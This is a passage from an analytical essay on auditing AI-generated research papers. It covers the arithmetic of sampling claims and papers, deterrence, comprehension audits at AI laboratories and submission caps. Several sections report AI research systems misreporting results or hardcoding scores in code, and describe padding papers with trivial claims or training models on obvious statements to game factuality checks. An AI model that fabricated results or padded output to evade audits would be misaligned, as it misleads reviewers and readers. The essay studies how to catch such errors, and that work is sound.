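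To illustrate how quickly this happens with invented numbers, suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. Each check has a 50% chance of coming out favourable if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, and the journal asks for five favourable checks.

| Checks run privately | Chance the claim is true after five favourable checks |
|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 64% |
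| 200 | 51% |

The published table of five checks could look the same in all four cases. A reader couldn't judge it without knowing how many checks the author ran, which usually only the trace could show.

A journal could respond by requiring more checks, but the number would have to grow with the author's capacity to search. The blogger dyb summarises Fishman and Sekeres's estimates in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. An automated reproduction took 14 minutes, compared with 40 hours for the fastest human re-analysis in their comparison, so they estimate that the work now takes about 1/172 of the effort it used to. To keep false findings at 5% of accepted papers, a journal that used to require 50 favourable checks would then need about 7,000. Fishman and Sekeres use this figure to illustrate why counting checks no longer works, and it depends on a single timing of one system.

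Their alternative is to fix the full list of reasonable analyses before anyone sees the results, and to draw the audit's checks from that list. If the editor picks the checks at random, the author's private search no longer matters. With the invented numbers above, one randomly chosen check with a favourable result raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 91%, and two raise it to 99%. But a true claim would fail a single check half the time, so an editor would need a larger sample to avoid rejecting good papers. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, whereas real checks on the same data often overlap, in which case each adds less information.

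The multiverse assessments come close to this alternative, because an agent that didn't write the paper draws up the list and the program runs every combination it selects. Lower costs weaken the author's own checks, but they also let someone else afford to run a fuller set. The person commissioning the assessment has to be independent too, because an author who could try several models and submit the most flattering assessment would bring back the selection problem.

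Sekeres also points out a gap that no amount of checking within one paper can close. An author can test many hypotheses and write up only the one that passes. If a false hypothesis has a 1% chance of surviving a full audit, and the author tries 100 independent false hypotheses, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Automated research systems make this kind of search easy. Novy-Marx and Velikov started with more than 30,000 candidate signals and kept 95. An auditor who re-analysed those 95 without knowing about the rest would overestimate how strong the evidence was.

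## Checking a sample of the claims in one paper

To save money, an auditor could check a few randomly chosen claims in a paper and accept the paper if they all hold up. It's less clear how much passing should raise confidence in the unchecked claims.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) works this out for AI-generated summaries and reports in digital libraries, and the arithmetic applies equally well to research papers.

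### What a pass is worth

Suppose a paper has $n$ claims, $f$ of them bad, and an auditor checks $b$ claims at random without checking any claim twice. Assume for now that the auditor never makes a mistake. There are $\binom{n}{b}$ equally likely samples, and $\binom{n-f}{b}$ of them contain no bad claim, so the chance that the bad paper passes is

$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

If a paper makes 10 claims, 2 of them bad, and an auditor checks 5 at random, there are 252 possible samples. Of these, 56 include neither bad claim, so the paper passes 22% of the time.

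Someone deciding whether to trust a paper needs the reverse probability: given that the paper passed, how likely is it to have no bad claims? Let $g$ be the probability that the paper is good before anyone audits it. A good paper always passes, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,q}$$

If half of all papers are good and $q$ is 22%, a pass raises the probability that a paper is good from 50% to 82%. If $q$ were 100%, a pass would leave that probability at 50%.

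Whether 82% is enough depends on how the harm from accepting a bad paper compares with the benefit of accepting a good one. If the benefit is $V$ and the harm is $L$, accepting makes sense only when the probability that the paper is good is at least $L/(V+L)$. A journal that considers the harm nine times as large as the benefit would need 90%.

### Why longer papers need more checks

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on claims from FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark that labels each claim as supported or not. They assembled sets of claims to stand in for documents, 1,000 good and 1,000 bad for each setting, and simulated 20 audits of each. These are the results with two bad claims per bad set and five checks:

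| | 10 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sets that pass | 22% | 88% |
| All sets that pass | 61% | 94% |
| Sets that are good, among those that pass | 82% | 53% |

A pass on a set of 80 claims is almost no evidence that the set is good, since half of the sets were good to begin with. Quality would wrongly appear to have improved if judged only by the overall pass rate.

The simulation was bound to agree with the formula because it treated the benchmark's labels as the findings of an auditor who makes no mistakes. It shows how large the effect is, but it doesn't test how sampling works on real papers.

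A simple approximation explains the effect. Each bad claim escapes the sample with probability $1 - b/n$, so all $f$ escape with a probability of about $(1 - b/n)^f$. When $b$ is a small share of $n$, this is close to $e^{-bf/n}$. Solving for $b$ gives the number of checks needed to keep wrong passes down to $q$:

$$b \approx \frac{n}{f} \ln \frac{1}{q}$$

If a paper doubles in length but still has two bad claims, the auditor needs about twice as many checks. If the number of bad claims also doubles, $n/f$ and the number of checks stay the same. In the simulations where a fifth of the claims were bad at every length, the probability that a passing set was good fell only from 82% to 76% as the number of claims rose from 10 to 80.

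The approximation overstates the number of checks needed when the sample includes a large share of the paper's claims. For 48 claims, 2 of them bad, and a tolerated $q$ of one in nine, it gives 53 checks, more than there are claims. The earlier form, $(1 - b/n)^f$, gives $b \approx n(1 - q^{1/f})$, or 32 checks, which matches the exact answer.

### A paper with 48 claims

The papers in the FabScore study had an average of 48 claims, about 10 of them mismatches. For a paper of that length, the chance that a random sample misses every bad claim is:

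| Claims checked | 10 bad claims | 2 bad claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 66% |
| 24 | 0.03% | 24% |
| 32 | almost 0% | 11% |

If half of all papers are good and each bad paper has 10 bad claims, an auditor who checks nine claims and finds no errors can be 90% confident that the paper is good. If bad papers have only two bad claims each, the auditor has to check 32. Checking half the claims in a paper with two bad ones misses both about a quarter of the time.

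An auditor doesn't know $f$ in advance, but the results of Chen and colleagues give some idea of it. Their average of 10 mismatches per paper is misleading, because 75 of the 144 papers had none and the other 69 had about 21 each. The last column below applies the formula to an affected paper of average length from each source:

| Source | Claims per paper | Mismatches per affected paper | Chance that five checks miss them all |
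|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Agent | 18 | 18 | near 0% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 51 | 34 | 0.3% |
| The AI Scientist | 42 | 14 | 12% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 90 | 18 | 32% |
| FARS | 45 | 2 | 79% |

These figures are rough and probably understate the chance of missing a bad paper, because the number of mismatches varies from paper to paper and those with only a few are much easier to miss. Even so, a small sample is much better for catching systems that make many errors than for confirming that a more reliable system made none. Five checks would expose nearly every bad MLR-Agent paper. For FARS, where 90% of papers had no mismatch, passing five checks would raise the chance that a paper has none from 90% to only about 92%.

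Unverifiable claims weaken the sample further. In the accepted Agents4Science papers, more than two thirds of claims were unverifiable, so five random draws would give fewer than two definite verdicts on average, and getting five would take about 16 draws. An auditor could replace each unverifiable claim with another draw, but should still report how many there were, because otherwise a producer could keep a wrong number from being caught by leaving out the code behind it.

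### When the auditor makes mistakes

Real auditors miss some of the bad claims they check. In *Beyond fabrication*, a language model judged whether numbers in AI-written papers were supported, using the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the project's result files. It accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, so its recall was 64%.

With recall $r$, a bad claim escapes unless the auditor both samples it and recognises it. The chance of a wrong pass becomes roughly

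$$q \approx \left(1 - r\,\frac{b}{n}\right)^f$$

If an auditor checks 24 claims in the 48-claim paper with two bad claims, lowering its recall from 100% to 64% raises the chance of wrongly passing the paper from 24% to 46%. Even checking all 48 claims would leave a 13% chance of missing both errors, because $(1-0.64)^2 \approx 0.13$. This assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent. If the two errors were so alike that the auditor always caught both or neither, the chance would be 36%. Once an auditor has checked most of a paper, using a better or different auditor may therefore help more than checking a larger sample.

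Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, derive a similar limit for a person who checks a language model's work one random piece at a time. If the person carries out a check correctly with probability at least $c$, and a correct check would pass a false result with probability at most $q_1$, then the actual check passes it with probability at most

$$1 - c\,(1 - q_1)$$

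This worst case assumes that every botched check counts as a pass. They also point out that each additional check is another chance to wrongly reject a true result.

False alarms quickly become a serious problem as the number of checks grows. The language model in *Beyond fabrication* failed to recognise about 5% of the supported numbers. At that rate, a paper with no errors would pass all of its checks 77% of the time with five checks, but only 29% of the time with 24. Automatically rejecting every flagged paper would discard most sound papers at 24 checks, so a person has to review the flags. A sound paper would raise an average of 1.2 false alarms over 24 checks, and reviewing them would cost $15 at 15 minutes each and $50 an hour.

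The checking program in *Beyond fabrication* is stricter. It certifies a number only if the labels around it in the result files match the paper's description. It certified only seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, but also only about a third of the supported ones. Almost any sound paper would therefore fail a sample of five. The program is useful for clearing some claims at almost no cost, as long as nobody treats the rest as errors.

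### Set-up cost makes extra checks cheap

When an auditor checks a sample, the cost formula from earlier becomes $C = S + b \cdot c + H$. The table below uses an invented set-up cost of $20, leaves out human time and shows three possible prices per check:

| Claims checked | Chance of missing 2 bad claims | At $0.10 a check | At $1 a check | At $10 a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | $20.50 | $25 | $70 |
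| 24 | 24% | $22.40 | $44 | $260 |
| 48 | 0% | $24.80 | $68 | $500 |

Sampling makes little sense when each check costs ten cents. The auditor has already spent $20 getting the project to work, and checking every claim instead of five adds only $4.30. It would add $430 if each check cost $10.

Both ends of this range are realistic. FactReview's model calls cost less than three cents a claim. The repeated STAI-X audits used about 6.4 million tokens per result, including set-up. At GPT-6 Sol's input prices, those tokens would cost about $1.30 to $13. A sensible auditor would therefore compare every number with the stored results and sample only the claims that need an expensive run.

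Sampling claims saves almost nothing when a project fails during preparation. In the study by Yue and colleagues, nine of the 28 projects with code failed at that stage.

### Sampling by experiment

Bad claims in AI-generated papers often share a cause, though the formulas so far have treated them as scattered at random. Submission 307 to Agents4Science claimed a 15–30% improvement over competing methods on real data, but Chen and colleagues found that its code contained no such comparison. A single line of the program listed four scores for the new method (0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65), and a line like that can produce a whole row of bad numbers.

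Public health researchers have faced the same problem. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, planned checks on household records kept by community health workers in Rwanda. A careless worker makes many errors, so checking another record from the same worker adds less information than checking one from a different worker. Under moderate clustering (a correlation of 0.1 between records from the same worker), 20 records from 20 different workers were enough to tell good areas from bad ones within the chosen error limits. With only two workers, meeting the same limits required 136 records, which is more than the two would normally have between them.

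But reaching each new worker takes time and money. They therefore split the cost into two parts:

$$\text{cost} = C_m\,m + C_k\,m\,k$$

Here $m$ is the number of workers, $k$ is the number of records checked per worker, $C_m$ is the cost of adding a worker, and $C_k$ is the cost of adding a record. At $500 per worker and $10 per record, the cheapest plan was to check 15 records from each of three workers, for $1,950. Checking one record from each of 20 workers would have cost $10,200.

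In a paper, the experiment plays the part of the worker and its reported numbers are the records. Running a script is the expensive part, while comparing another number from its output costs very little. Suppose the 48 claims come from eight experiments with six numbers each. The table gives the chance of missing every error, first when one faulty script has spoiled all six of its numbers, and then when two unrelated numbers are wrong:

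| What the auditor checks | One faulty script | Two unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five numbers from one experiment | 88% | 80% |
| Five numbers at random | 50% | 80% |
| One number from each of five experiments | 38% | 80% |
| All six numbers from each of five experiments | 38% | 14% |

Spreading the five checks over five experiments helps if the errors come from a shared script, and does no harm otherwise. The approach in the last row requires the same five runs as the one above it, so it should take only slightly more work, and it catches far more of the unrelated errors. Unrelated errors are also common. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in *Beyond fabrication*, 47 appeared in the project's files but were misreported. For example, a number might come from a different model, or be a single run reported as an average or a standard deviation reported as a mean. Mistakes like these can affect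 one number without affecting those around it.

An auditor who samples an experiment also has to read its code. Re-running a script with fixed scores would reproduce them perfectly.

This approach is weak because nobody knows the amount of clustering beforehand. When Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues simulated stronger clustering than a plan had assumed, errors often exceeded the limits, and plans that relied on fewer workers were affected more. For a new research system, it's safer to start with many experiments and check fewer numbers in each, if the scripts take little compute to run. This is easier when a project has a separate folder for each experiment, as in ResearchArena, because the auditor can see which numbers belong together.

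### Padding a paper with easy claims

Adding true claims to a paper makes its false ones harder to find. If a paper has 10 important numbers and 2 are wrong, five random checks miss both errors 22% of the time. If the paper also reports 38 correct but trivial numbers, such as the sizes of standard datasets or separate results for runs that it also averages, five checks miss both errors 80% of the time. Reducing that to 22% would take about 25 checks. At $1 a check, the auditor spends an extra $20, while the extra numbers may have cost the producer a few cents.

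Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, studied this kind of scoring, in which a test splits a text into claims and reports the share that are true. They found that language models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could score over 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. To prevent this, they filter the claims before anyone checks them, dropping any claim that follows from another on the list and giving little weight to claims that would be true of almost any subject, such as that a person exists.

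FabScore's extraction rules give some protection against padding, but not when a paper reports many real but unimportant results. A thorough paper with a long appendix has the same effect on a fixed sample, even if the padding isn't deliberate.

An auditor could check a fixed share of the claims instead of a fixed number. If a paper contained two errors, checking half of its claims would miss both 22% of the time with 10 claims and 24% of the time with 48. The risk stays about the same, but the auditor's costs depend on how many claims the producer makes. Bańka and Chudziak suggest limiting the length of the output instead, which for papers could mean capping the number of reported results.

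The auditor could also sample only from the core claims. Padding then has no effect unless the producer can influence which claims count as core. In an example from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, a person reviewing an AI-written conference schedule writes out the full list of requirements before questioning the model, so that its answers can't change what the reviewer checks. An auditor of a generated paper should likewise draw up the list of core claims independently, and pick the sample only after the producer has submitted the final paper, code and results.

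## Auditing a random sample of papers

An auditor who checks only a sample of a paper's claims still pays the paper's set-up cost, so one with a limited budget might instead pick whole papers at random from a producer, a journal or a conference and skip the rest.

The value of such a sample depends on what the auditor wants from it. The aim may be to estimate how often papers fail, to deter careless work, or to correct the individual papers that are wrong. Suppose an auditor who never makes mistakes can afford 200 audits a year, and 10% of papers would fail one:

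| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error on the failure rate (95% confidence) | ±3.7 points | ±4.1 points |
| Penalty needed to deter careless work | 5 times the gain | 50 times the gain |
| Failing papers found | 20 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 |

Growth in the number of papers hardly affects the estimate, but it makes deterrence ten times harder and raises the share of failing papers that go undiscovered from 80% to 98%.

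### Estimating how often papers fail

Let $\varphi$ be the share of papers that would fail an audit. A randomly chosen paper passes with probability $1-\varphi$. If the auditor picks $m$ papers from a much larger stream, they all pass with a probability of about $(1-\varphi)^m$, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-\varphi)^m$$

To make this chance at least $P$, the auditor needs

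$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-\varphi)}$$

The table gives the number of audits for three values of $P$. The first three rows are from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), and the last follows from the same formula.

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
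| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 |

Once a stream of papers is large, its size barely affects the number of audits needed. At a 2% failure rate, a 99% chance of finding at least one failing paper takes 204 audits in a stream of 1,000 papers, 226 in a stream of 10,000, and at most 228 in a stream of any size. The number is much lower only in small streams, such as one of 100 papers with two failing, where the auditor would have to check 90.

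This makes estimation cheap for a mass producer. A review with a FactReview report costs about $24, so 228 audits would cost about $5,500, compared with about $81,000 to generate 10,000 papers with *Spark-to-Paper*.

However, finding one failure doesn't establish the failure rate, and a small clean sample doesn't rule out a high one. If 17 audits find no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 16%, since a producer with that rate would pass 17 audits about 5% of the time. After 228 clean audits, the upper limit falls to 1.3%.

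Auditors' mistakes matter most for reliable producers. If an auditor recognises only half of the failing papers, a true failure rate of 2% looks like 1%, and it takes 459 audits to have a 99% chance of finding a failure. False alarms raise the estimate. An auditor who wrongly fails 5% of sound papers would report a failure rate of about 5% for a producer with no bad papers, so a person has to confirm the failures before anyone quotes the rate.

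### Comprehension audits at AI laboratories

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed random audits of research inside the leading AI companies, where AI produces more work than people can review. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a doctoral student. No company has tried this yet.

The auditors choose among contributions, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the runs and accepted their results is accountable for the whole contribution. There are limits on how many audits the auditors can do in each period and how much time any one team must spend on them.

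Within that budget, they can choose contributions for their importance or novelty, because the records suggest that nobody reviewed them carefully, or at random. Bodkin and colleagues want some of the audits to be random so that failure rates are comparable over time. After looking through the files, auditors may decide that a contribution doesn't need a meeting, unless it was picked at random. If they could excuse randomly picked teams that looked competent, the failure rate among the rest would overstate the overall rate.

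Bodkin and colleagues assume that failures are independent. This assumption is unnecessary if the auditors draw contributions at random from the whole company, because the formula depends only on the overall share of bad contributions. It matters if they take several contributions from the same team, whose failures may share a cause.

The team gets only short notice of the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes. The team members explain the design, code, process and results without AI help, and for every important aspect at least one of them has to give an adequate answer. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody knows.

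If a team fails an audit, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors have verified that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal. Failures aren't supposed to count against individuals in their performance reviews.

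These audits test whether people understand the work, not whether it is right. The grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures, so a team could pass while defending a wrong conclusion. An accurate paper that nobody had read would fail. A comprehension audit of AI-generated papers could therefore show whether anyone can answer an auditor's questions, but it couldn't replace a check of the code and results.

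Auditing a random sample also takes a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues outline a pilot with at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if the failure rate is 10%. They estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit, excluding staff time for onboarding the auditors and giving them access. At that pace, the 228 audits needed for a 2% failure rate would take one auditor more than five years. A small team could realistically do 17 audits a quarter, but that would reliably detect only a widespread loss of understanding.

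### Deterring careless work

Random audits can also improve unaudited papers, if producers take more care because their work might be picked. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to happen to some extent, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully.

Suppose a producer gains $G$ per paper by cutting corners. An audit happens with probability $a$, detects the careless work with probability $d$, and leads to a penalty $F$. Cutting corners doesn't pay if

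$$a \, d \, F > G$$

If the auditor checks 200 of 1,000 papers, $a$ is 20%, and with perfect detection the penalty must exceed five times the gain. If the auditor checks 200 of 10,000 papers, $a$ is 2% and the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain. If the auditor catches only half of the careless papers it audits, these multiples double to 10 and 100.

Cutting corners may save an author little money. If skipping the automatic checks in *Spark-to-Paper* saved about $7.50 a paper and brought no other benefit, a penalty of $375 would be enough to deter it at 10,000 papers. But a publication can also help an author get a job or a grant. If cutting corners is worth $1,000 to an author, the penalty has to exceed $50,000, which no journal could realistically charge. A ban or a damaged reputation might cost an established researcher that much, though.

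False alarms weaken deterrence because careful producers risk the penalty too. If an audit wrongly fails a careful paper with probability $w$, the condition becomes

$$a \, (d - w) \, F > G$$

With $d$ at 80% and $w$ at 10%, the penalty has to be about 7 times the gain for 1,000 papers and 71 times for 10,000. A careful author's average loss is about 14% of $G$ per paper in both cases, but with 10,000 papers it falls on a smaller share of authors, who each lose ten times as much. A journal with large penalties and few audits would therefore need to spend more on confirming each failure and hearing appeals.

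A different model of incentives leaves out penalties altogether. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, suppose that a researcher divides one unit of effort between doing sound work and making a paper look good. A share $e$ goes to sound work, and the researcher maximises

$$f(e) + (1-q)\,\gamma\,(1-e)$$

Here $f(e)$ is the reward for sound work, $q$ is the chance that reviewers properly verify the paper, and $\gamma$ is the return on appearance when they don't. The reward rises more slowly as $e$ grows, so the researcher does no sound work if $(1-q)\gamma$ is at least as large as the return on the first bit of it.

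As an invented example, suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the first bit of sound work returns 0.9. If reviewers verify 20% of papers, the return on appearance is 0.8, so the researcher still does some sound work. Verifying only 2% raises that return to 0.98, which is more than 0.9, and sound work stops. Rare checks can't deter much in this model because a check only removes the benefit of looking good. Adding a large penalty could deter more, if the producer has something to lose.

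### Producers with nothing to lose

A producer who submits under a disposable name can escape a ban by switching to another. If the journal can only reject the paper, a careless producer keeps $G$ whenever the audit doesn't catch the paper and otherwise loses only the small cost of generating it, so trying again under another name is almost always worthwhile.

Someone who submits many papers also risks more by using a single name. At an audit rate of 2%, a person who submits 50 papers under one name has a 64% chance of at least one audit, and a failed audit could lead the journal to examine the other 49. If the same person submits each paper under a different name, a failed audit exposes only that paper.

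Several venues limit authors' anonymity. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has dropped anonymous submission for 2027, and its call for papers requires all listed authors to be human and responsible for the submission. ICLR still hides authors' names from reviewers but publishes them after the review, even for rejected papers. Its organisers consider this long-standing rule especially valuable now that AI can produce papers whose authors don't understand them.

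Newcomers are a harder case, because they have little reputation to lose even when they are honest. ICLR's organisers found that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to serve as a reviewer. About 40% of those papers had authors who had submitted more than one such paper. The conference rejected a quarter without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But many were excellent, so treating every unknown author as a likely cheat would exclude good work.

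For ICLR 2027, each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. This limits how much anyone can submit under a new name, but qualified researchers could sell or give away their names to get around it. The organisers acknowledge the risk of such "gift authorships" and say they are watching for them. Auditors could check for this by asking the senior author to explain the work.

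### Correcting individual papers

An auditor has to find bad papers to correct them, and checking a random sample finds, on average, only the same share of the bad papers as the share of all papers checked. If an auditor can check a fixed number of papers and the number produced grows $k$-fold, the share checked falls to $1/k$ of what it was.

You and colleagues express the same idea in terms of claims:

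$$q = \min\left\{1, \frac{B}{R\,C}\right\}$$

Here $R$ is the number of claims arriving in a period, $C$ is the cost of getting decisive evidence on one claim, and $B$ is the total capacity for checking. When demand exceeds capacity, doubling the number of claims halves the share that reviewers can verify. Doubling capacity or halving the cost of a check would restore that share.

The economist Wolfgang Kuhle adds readers who decide which papers to check. In Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, subtitled "Free to Write, Costly to Read", authors differ in reputation $\rho$, which is the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. Using a correct result is worth $V$ to a reader, and using a wrong one does damage $D$. The reader has three options:

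- ignore the paper, for a payoff of 0
- trust it without checking, for $\rho V - (1-\rho)D$
- verify it and use it only if it's correct, for $\rho V - c_v$, where $c_v$ is the cost of verification

Readers prefer verifying to ignoring if $\rho V$ is at least $c_v$, and prefer verifying to trusting if $(1-\rho)D$ is at least $c_v$. They therefore verify authors with middling reputations, ignore those below and trust those above. With $V = 1$, $D = 2$ and a verification cost of 0.2, readers verify authors with reputations between 20% and 90%. At a cost of 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%. At a cost of two thirds, the range disappears, and readers trust authors with reputations above two thirds and ignore those below.

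Verification becomes harder to obtain in the model because readers have a fixed total amount of attention, $A$, and each check uses $\kappa$ of it. They can check at most $A/\kappa$ papers, however many appear. Authors write more as writing takes less effort, since even an unread paper brings some benefit, such as a longer publication list. As the effort needed to write a paper approaches zero, the number of papers grows without limit while the number of verified papers stays the same, so the verified share approaches zero.

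In Kuhle's account, readers respond to the shortage by relying on authors' names. He cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only its Nobel laureate author's name, compared with 65% when they saw only the junior author's. A random audit wouldn't fix the shortage, but it would give every author, unknown or famous, some chance of being checked.

### How fast submissions are growing

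The growth figure below for the AAAI conference comes from Verma (2026), *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, and the NeurIPS figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). STOC's organisers give rounded numbers for STOC and ICLR, and the 2027 count for STOC comes from its public list of submissions. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.

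| Venue | Earlier | Later | Growth | Share checked, if all were checked before and capacity is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | about half as many (2025) | nearly 29,000 (2026) | about 2 times | about 50% |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times | 44% |
| ICLR | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) | 3 times | 33% |
| STOC | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) | 2.1 times | 48% |
| arXiv, January to August | 181,595 (2025) | 230,322 (2026) | 1.3 times | 79% |

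NeurIPS submissions rose further in 2026, to 30,709. AI doesn't explain all of this growth. ICLR's organisers note that much of the rise in machine learning papers came before AI tools could contribute much to research.

The increases are also far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing might suggest. In Kuhle's model, halving that cost at least doubles the number of papers an ignored or trusted author writes. In practice, tokens are only part of the cost, and people still spend time choosing, reading and submitting papers. That could change if more producers automate those steps.

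### Is attention really fixed?

The number of reviewers has grown along with submissions. AAAI's programme committee tripled to 28,000 members while its submissions doubled, according to Verma. For ICLR's 2026 conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each (ICLR, 2026). At the same workload per reviewer and number of reviews per submission, 60,000 submissions would need about 55,000 reviewers. ICLR's organisers doubt that a field with many more newcomers than experts can supply enough qualified people.

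Machine assistance can help reviewers cover more papers in less time. At the speed of the assisted reviewers in the FactReview study, reading all 60,000 ICLR submissions once would take about 24,800 hours, less than the 31,900 hours needed to read 20,000 unaided. The machine-generated reports would cost about $192,000.

On those numbers, assistance has more than made up for a tripling of submissions. But the estimates come from students who passed on only some of the problems in each report. At the pace of the specialists in the Kim study, about 1,140 hours per 1,000 papers, the same task would take 68,400 hours for 60,000 papers, more than twice the unaided total for 20,000. Whether people can keep up therefore depends heavily on how carefully they check the machine's reports.

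In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed total amount of attention. In the longer run, they verify a wider range of authors only if the attention needed per check falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. In his example, it falls twice as fast. By the time the cost of writing has halved, a check takes a quarter of the attention it did at the start, and readers can verify everything.

Cheaper tokens alone don't meet this condition, because they also make papers cheaper to write. If token prices fell by 90%, the cost of a *Spark-to-Paper* manuscript would drop from $8.10 to 81 cents, but the cost of an assisted review would drop only from about $24 to $21, because most of it is the reader's time. The review would then cost 26 times as much as the paper, up from three times. If no person were involved, the cost of the review would drop from $3.20 to 32 cents, and its ratio to the cost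 of the paper wouldn't change.

The assumption of fixed attention is therefore wrong for machine checks. AAAI's AI reviews had already shown that a conference can use a machine to read every submission. A static check of every paper with code also looks affordable, and would make sampling unnecessary at that depth. The assumption still roughly holds for expert judgment, and expensive re-execution is similarly limited by computing power.

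Removing people from the process would save the most money but make errors harder to notice. Kuhle cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the auditor misses the same errors as the model that wrote the paper, auditing every paper won't reveal them. Having human experts audit a small random sample would help measure how often the machine auditor is wrong, and the sample wouldn't have to grow with the number of papers.

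### Limiting how much each author submits

Venues can also slow the growth in submissions directly. STOC limits each author to five submissions for 2027. Its organisers want to keep the total low enough for meaningful discussion. Without new limits, they expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more. They received 1,665 even with the cap, about twice as many as the year before. It isn't known how many they would have received without the cap.

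A cap on submissions per author doesn't limit the number of authors. Nee and colleagues found that the share of mathematics authors on arXiv with at least ten submissions in eight months rose from 0.21% to 0.49% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with at least five rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. Over 96% still posted fewer than five papers, so a limit of five per author at one conference would rarely affect them.

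ICLR's general limit of 20 papers is even looser. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers set the limit high partly to protect junior researchers, who may have no say over how many papers the head of their group signs.

The strictest of the three limits is at the American Journal of Political Science, where submissions rose 19% in a year and one scholar submitted six manuscripts within four months. Its *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) allows each person three submissions in any twelve months, with a fourth on request, and forbids using several profiles to get around the limit. The editors know of nobody who has recently published more than three articles there in a year, so they expect to lose very little good work. They suggest that prolific authors send their other manuscripts to more suitable journals,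 so some of the reviewing moves there.

If a cap reduces the number of submissions, it makes audits more effective. With 5,000 papers instead of 10,000, the same 200 audits would cover 4% instead of 2%, and the penalty needed for deterrence would fall from 50 times the gain to 25 times. Limited submission slots also give authors a reason to submit only their best work, and make losing the right to submit a more serious punishment.

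STOC combines its cap with a test of every paper. An author must record a 20-to-30-minute talk explaining the work, and the video instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching all 1,665 talks would take roughly 700 hours, less time than auditors would spend on Bodkin's 22 comprehension audits, and reviewers can skip any they don't need. But an author can rehearse a recorded talk with AI help, and reviewers can't ask questions during it.

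## Checking the most important or suspicious claims first

Random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, from the paper's main result to the size of a standard dataset. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that claims in real documents may differ in importance, but their simulations ignore this. Triage deliberately directs more of the checking to some claims than others. An auditor can rank claims by how much depends on them (consequence) or by how likely they are to be wrong (suspicion).

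Ranking claims by importance can give a different order from ranking them by suspicion. A careful paper's main result may matter a great deal but almost certainly be right, while a running time in the appendix may well be wrong but harm nobody. One way to combine the rankings is to estimate the expected harm. If a claim is wrong with probability $p$, relying on the error would cost $L$, and a check catches errors with probability $r$, then the check saves $r\,p\,L$ on average. The best claims to check are those that save the most per dollar of checking. If two checks cost the same and are equally likely to catch an error, a claim with a 1% chance of being wrong and $10,000 at stake should be checked before one with a 30% chance and $100 at stake, because the expected losses are $100 and $30.

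FactReview gave core claims priority for execution. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests fact-checking on long AI-written research reports, selects claims by both importance and suspicion. In its example, 40% of the sample comes from the most important of five levels, 35% from the next, then 20% and 5%, and nothing from the least important. Claims that an automatic checker labels unsupported get extra weight.

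### A priority score for claims

Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a shared record of the checking that researchers already do. Someone who checks a proof step or runs a paper's code would attach the result to that exact claim and version, so that others could reuse it. The system would then direct people to the checks that would add the most, using this score:

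$$P_{ij\ell} \propto \frac{F_{ij}\,U_i\,V_i\,N_i\,I_{ij}\,G_{i\ell}}{C_{ij\ell}}$$

Here $i$ is the claim, $j$ is the person who might check it and $\ell$ is the depth of the check.

- $F$ (fit) is the person's competence for the task.
- $U$ (uncertainty) is how unsettled the existing evidence is.
- $V$ (value) is how much follows from the claim being true or false.
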